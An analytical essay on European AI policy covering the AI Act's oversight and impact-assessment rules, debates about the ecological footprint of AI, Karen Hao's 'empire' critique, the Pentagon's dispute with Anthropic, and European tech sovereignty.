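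In Vienna, industry representatives argued for waiting, saying that nobody can properly regulate a technology before it exists. The politicians answered that waiting made no sense because AI would never be finished. The history of the AI Act suggests that both had a point. After the European Commission proposed it in 2021, the Parliament and member states had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs.

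The final law adopts part of what Albrecht wanted. Its rules on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment or policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their results and stop them safely. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. These duties don't cover who pays for damage a machine does, so they don't answer Albrecht's question about the delivery robot.

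Albrecht wanted an impact assessment from every developer, but the law is much narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, it requires assessments only from certain users of high-risk systems: public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it might harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. They must then report the results to the authorities.

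An ordinary private company that uses AI to choose between job applicants doesn't have to carry out this assessment, even though recruitment counts as high-risk. Nobody has to estimate how many jobs a system will replace, though job loss was the social consequence Albrecht talked about most. The 2026 amendments, which appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the assessment a little easier by letting organisations reuse parts of the one they may already have to do under data protection law.

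None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing, and the first impact assessments are due the same day. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028.

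The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The first standard came out only in October 2026. Nobody will have to follow the rules until more than ten years after Albrecht asked for them.

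### Braidotti's objection

In an interview published more than a year after Albrecht's, Rosi Braidotti, a philosopher at Utrecht University, told Standaert that it was "ridiculous" to set technology against humanity. She invited readers who disliked technology to throw away their devices, but said most couldn't because the devices had become extensions of themselves.

Braidotti and Albrecht both expected machines to replace a great many jobs, and both wanted politicians to act at European level before companies decided everything. Braidotti was more specific about economic policy. She wanted the EU to have the power to tax and redistribute, to break the monopolies of companies such as Facebook and Uber, and to train people for new work. She warned that people who lost their jobs would otherwise turn to the far right.

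Albrecht and Braidotti disagreed about what a robot is. Albrecht saw robots as tools that exist to serve people, and thought that losing control of them would mean losing control of human values. Braidotti imagined robots in 2049 as "friends and co-workers", whom people would accept because everyone had shared in the income the robots produced. She also distrusted talk of "the human". The old ideal of humanity had left out women, indigenous people, refugees and nature, so she would want to know which humans were in control. Similarly, she asked transhumanists, who want to enhance people so that they can keep up with machines, who decides which people get enhanced.

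Her view still leaves a need for Albrecht's responsible human, because someone has to stop the car however closely people and machines have grown together. But it also shows why naming a supervisor may not be enough. People who work with a system every day tend to trust it too much, and a supervisor who always accepts its answers has no real control over it. The AI Act requires developers to help human overseers stay aware of this tendency.

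Braidotti also insisted on considering the technological revolution together with the current mass loss of species, which biologists call the sixth extinction. Her example was Bitcoin, which relies on a shared digital record called a blockchain. She called it wonderful technology but asked whether it should exist, since by one calculation blockchain used as much electricity as Iceland. Given the extinction, the new industrial age looked to her like suicide unless societies also began sharing resources with the rest of nature.

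This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview, in which she found the same revolution exciting and hoped for free internet across Europe. She complained that politicians wouldn't admit that "we can't afford the fourth industrial age", but she didn't say which parts of it she would give up. The Belgian Greens also wanted to keep digital change within environmental limits, and the Spanish MP Rosa Martínez planned to study whether scarce materials would restrict the production of new devices. Albrecht was cautious about nuclear power and coal but didn't mention what robots would consume.

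## Can AI be made just and ecologically sustainable, according to its authors?

Braidotti doubted in 2019 that the planet could sustain a new industrial age, but she didn't say what she would give up. Florent Marcellesi, a former MEP and co-spokesperson of the Spanish Greens, began to address what to give up in *Is a Green and Just AI Possible?*, which the Green European Journal published on 11 February 2025. Brave New Europe republished it six days later as *Can AI be sustainable and just?* His answer is roughly yes, provided that Europe builds AI differently and uses it sparingly.

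### What Marcellesi would keep

Marcellesi's list of harms in the Green European Journal starts with surveillance. In 2023, two days before a large demonstration, Javier Milei's government in Argentina threatened to identify protesters by facial recognition and cut their benefits. Few people came. The threat of losing benefits probably deterred people at least as much as the cameras did, but the cameras made that threat believable. In Russia, police used similar software to find and arrest people who had attended Alexei Navalny's funeral. In Amsterdam, the authorities used an algorithm to classify young people from poor neighbourhoods by how likely they were to become delinquents.

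He also cites China's social credit system as an example of AI scoring citizens. This example is weaker, because the system has no single national score and consists mostly of blacklists and records of unpaid debts and broken regulations.

He is calmer about jobs than the Greens were in 2017. He cites the International Labour Organization, which expects AI mostly to complement existing jobs but sees a greater risk for women because so many do administrative work. He would rather ask whether AI will rid people of pointless jobs or make those jobs even more pointless.

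He sees promise in uses such as more efficient electricity grids, better climate models and the search for battery materials that need fewer scarce minerals. He notes that oil and gas companies also use AI to find more of both fuels. He sees no sense in using it for simple sums, shopping lists or the weather, which he compares to driving a Ferrari 500 metres to the bakery.

Marcellesi sets three conditions for European AI. It must respect citizens' rights and be transparent about its training data, because a model picks up the values in that data. It should be open-source, meaning anyone can use and adapt it, and public, as the World Wide Web became in 1993. Every decision about it must take its ecological impact into account.

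For the third condition, he borrows the idea of "frugal AI" from the French standards association. People would use AI only where it does real ecological or social good that a tool using less energy couldn't. He would grade uses by their ecological impact, much as the AI Act grades them by their risk to rights. If the impact was unacceptable, a simpler tool would replace AI. If it was high but the service met an important need, such as health or education, public rules would govern access. If it was minimal, anyone could use AI freely.

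But a shopping list needs very little computing, so under his grades it would probably count as minimal. People could go on asking for as many as they liked, while a useful climate model might be rationed. In *Beyond AI Futurism*, a later article in the journal, Schwope and Schröder (2025) avoid this by asking that AI's ecological impact be proportionate to its public value. That rules out pointless uses as well as polluting ones, though they admit that nobody yet has a robust way to do the accounting.

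### How much electricity and water?

Marcellesi's figures for individual chats are the weakest part of the article. He says that a short conversation with the latest ChatGPT model emits about 0.27 kilograms of CO2, so ten a day for a year would emit almost a tonne. At the world's average carbon intensity, emitting 0.27 kilograms would take more than half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, enough to run a modern fridge for a day. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2. Marcellesi's figure is 9,000 times as high. Google's figure excludes training and is lowered to reflect the clean power the company buys, and long tasks use far more energy than a median prompt, but none of this comes close to explaining the gap.

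He also says that ten queries consume half a litre of water. The estimate behind this was half a litre for ten to fifty answers from GPT-3, a model from 2020, so he uses the highest rate in that range. A footnote claims that AI data centres now emit as much CO2 as air traffic. All data centres together used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, which would mean roughly 200 million tonnes of CO2, or about a fifth of what aviation emits.

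Data centres' total electricity use gives him more support. Schröter (2026), in *EU warns on AI*, reports European Environment Agency figures showing that data centres used around 3 per cent of Europe's electricity in 2024 and over 20 per cent of Ireland's. The agency expects their demand in Europe to nearly double by 2030. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Delivers Keynote Address* cites a higher forecast from the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, a rise of up to 160 per cent by 2030.

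These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store photos, stream films and process bank payments. The EEA says only that AI is the main reason for the growth. If AI causes more than half of the near doubling, and Europe's total consumption stays about level, it will add between 1.5 and 3 per cent of Europe's electricity demand by 2030, which is a lot for one new use but a small share of the total.

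Marcellesi forecast that generative AI could use as much power by 2027 as Spain did in 2022. That would be more than half of what all the world's data centres used in 2024.

He is on firmer ground about efficiency. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, by its developers' account, used 10 to 40 times less energy than its larger competitors. Marcellesi hoped this would help put the industry on a diet, though he wanted better data first. More than a year later the EEA still expected demand to nearly double. Cheaper computing often leads people to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. (Marcellesi uses the term for something else, the multiplication of a small amount of water by billions of queries.)

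Water use is harder to judge. Schröter reports a forecast that data centres could consume 1,068 billion litres a year by 2028 for cooling and power generation, eleven times the 2024 estimate, but doesn't say which region it covers. Marcellesi's forecast of a fourfold rise between 2023 and 2028 is for the United States. Neither forecast shows what will happen in Europe, and a global total is little help in predicting whether a particular town will run short of water.

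EU law requires companies to record some of the missing data, but much of it isn't public. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this to the EU's AI Office if it asks, but they don't have to publish it. The rule leaves out water and exempts most open-source models, the kind Marcellesi wants Europe to build on. *Lagging Behind — But Not How You Think*, a student article from Utrecht University, criticises the EU for looking only at energy. A separate law requires operators of larger data centres to report their water use, but for the whole building rather than for AI alone.

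None of these rules lets an authority stop a use of AI because its footprint is too large, which Marcellesi's top grade would require. The EU has put more effort into how companies power their data centres. In E&E News' *Brussels to Big Tech*, EU energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen called for companies to support renewable and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels and to use their data centres' waste heat to warm homes and businesses.

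### Hao's AI empire

Karen Hao, an American journalist who spent years reporting on the AI industry, starts with the companies that make AI. In July 2026, Giussani asked her why she called the system an empire. She said that other metaphors, such as a parrot or a mirror, describe the technology, and that she also wanted to describe how companies produce it and how much economic and political power they gain by doing so.

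She gives four reasons for the name. The companies take resources that aren't theirs, namely people's data and the work of writers and artists. They exploit the labour of the people who help to make AI and of workers whose rights it erodes once employers adopt it. They control knowledge by paying for research and by trying to make their products the main way people learn about the world. They also claim a civilising mission, promising utopia if they build advanced AI first and warning of disaster if the "bad guys", usually China, do.

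The first reason is close to Zuboff's account of how companies take people's experience, but Hao's book, *Empire of AI* (2025), extends that account to land, power and water. *Too early to tell*, a review of the book by the Hungarian sociologist Tibor Dessewffy, highlights a planned data centre near Santiago in Chile. It would have used hundreds of litres of drinking water per second during a drought, and local resistance led to its rejection. Dessewffy also describes Hao's reporting on Venezuelans who prepared training data to survive their country's economic collapse.

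Hao says, without giving figures, that the companies "control and censor" science by "bankrolling most AI researchers". Nur Ahmed and colleagues found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry by 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. This makes her claim about funding plausible but doesn't prove it, because the figures cover only first jobs in North America.

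Companies do sometimes censor research. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it, and she lost her job in the dispute. But a funder can also shape research without forbidding anything, by deciding which questions get computers and staff. Dessewffy reads the book as making this milder argument, which is easier to defend.

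She is also too quick to say that the China argument has failed. She says Silicon Valley promised that light regulation at home and export controls on China would let American technology dominate the world. She counters that TikTok is now the most popular social media platform and that Chinese open-source models are spreading, even in the United States. But Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all have more users than TikTok, and TikTok succeeded worldwide well before the main controls on AI chips began in 2022.

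She is right about the open models, so the promised dominance is incomplete, but the United States still has the strongest models available to the public. That doesn't show whether stricter rules would have made its lead longer or shorter.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hao describes Washington and Silicon Valley as two empires in a fragile "alliance of convenience". Each treats the other as a tool and wants to prevail. She thinks the government won when Donald Trump fell out with Elon Musk, but lost to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the company still refused his terms, and Hao says "the government can do nothing about it".

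By the time the interview came out, the government had already put pressure on Anthropic, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to drop those as well. Otherwise he would either blacklist it or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force it to supply Claude without limits.

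Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal letters of 3 March made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled one designation unlawful. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.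 ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge didn't think the law treated openly stated restrictions as that kind of risk.

In October the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because so many of its systems contained the model, and had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

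Hao was right that Anthropic held out and that the Pentagon depended on the company. Even in August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, but this dependence only delayed the Pentagon.

The dispute also shows the limits of relying on a company's principles. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in a contract. The company had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that plenty of other suppliers had never raised such concerns. This strengthens Hao's conclusion that accountability has to come from the public and not from either empire, although she leaves out the courts.

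### Is it too early to judge?

Dessewffy shares many of Hao's worries but objects to her certainty. He points out that earlier digital technologies fulfilled neither the worst fears nor the greatest hopes, and he thinks the outcome of AI is just as open. He finds the comparison with empires underdeveloped, since the book's only explicit historical parallel is the British East India Company. He also thinks the book blames AI companies for inequalities that they used but didn't create. Badly paid data work was also a way for the Venezuelan workers to survive.

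Hao has a good reply to the first point. She told Giussani that AI "is not inevitable", because particular people at OpenAI chose to build ever larger language models and put them into a chatbot, so other people can choose differently. Her four charges also concern what companies already do, so they don't depend on a forecast. A job can be a data worker's best option and still be exploitative, and Venkatesh made the same argument about social media users.

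Dessewffy's doubts about her remedies are harder to answer. If a few companies hold most of the data, computers and money, publicly funded researchers will stay marginal unless they can compete at that scale or show that they don't need to. He adds that most users see AI as a convenience, not a political issue.

Hao's remedies depend on many people seeing AI as political. She wants workers to organise, students, teachers and health workers to help decide how their institutions use AI, and people who can do without the tools to boycott them. She also wants governments to create markets for alternatives and pay researchers and entrepreneurs to develop them, and the rest of society to have a say in what they build. Her model is the fashion industry, where organising, regulation and public anger improved some working conditions without requiring people to give up clothes.

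She admits that fashion is still far from perfect. It is also easier to boycott, because a shopper can pick another shirt, while many people use whatever AI their employer has bought. Unions are therefore more promising than boycotts for AI, since they can bargain over the employer's choice.

### What is sovereignty for?

Giussani asked Hao about the tech sovereignty package that the European Commission had recently adopted. Hao replied that sovereignty becomes vague as a goal in itself. She said Europe should want it in order to protect democracy and human rights, which it can't do while depending on systems that others develop in an authoritarian way. She hopes Europe can offer an alternative to the approaches of the United States and China.

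The Commission had planned the package around two laws. A Cloud and AI Development Act would strengthen European cloud services and make it easier to build data centres, and a second Chips Act would support the production of computer chips. The first goes back to the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, in which the Commission aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and promised faster permits for data centres that use resources efficiently.

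Judging by those plans, the package meets Hao's test only in part. With its own cloud services, Europe would be harder for foreign governments or companies to pressure, which would help protect its democracy. But the plans focus much more on capacity than on what Europeans should use it for. Schwope and Schröder complain that the action plan puts competitiveness first and no longer mentions safeguards. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, asks whether the EU wants bigger AI as fast as possible or democratic AI that is as sustainable as possible. Tripling capacity would also be hard to reconcile with Marcellesi's frugality, even in very efficient buildings.

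Schwope and Schröder would attach conditions to public money so that sovereignty serves a purpose. They would fund AI that helps cut emissions, reuse materials and strengthen democracy, not the pursuit of a general superintelligence. A British analysis they cite found that only one in seven of the country's AI companies focused on solving a specific problem, while about one in five received public funding. Governments therefore already have some influence over what companies build, if they choose to use it.

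### Reform, replace or refuse

Marcellesi mainly wants to reform AI by law and replace Silicon Valley's closed models with an open, public one, though he would refuse particular uses. Hao wants people to refuse today's products where they can, at least until better ones exist. She doesn't use them herself, for ethical reasons, because she is investigating the companies, and because they don't help much with her work. But she doesn't ask everyone to do the same, and she wants some kinds of AI to exist. Like Marx, who wants public digital services, she expects governments to help build the alternatives.

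The difference matters most for open-source AI. Marcellesi sees it as a way out of Big Tech's control, and cautiously includes DeepSeek, despite its censorship and his worries about Chinese surveillance. But a company can release an open model after taking writers' books without permission and paying its data workers badly, so openness alone wouldn't meet Hao's first two objections. A model whose makers had asked permission and paid everyone fairly, as Hao wants, could still run on gas-fired power, and she says little about energy in the interview. A government paying for AI could set conditions on permission, pay and energy.
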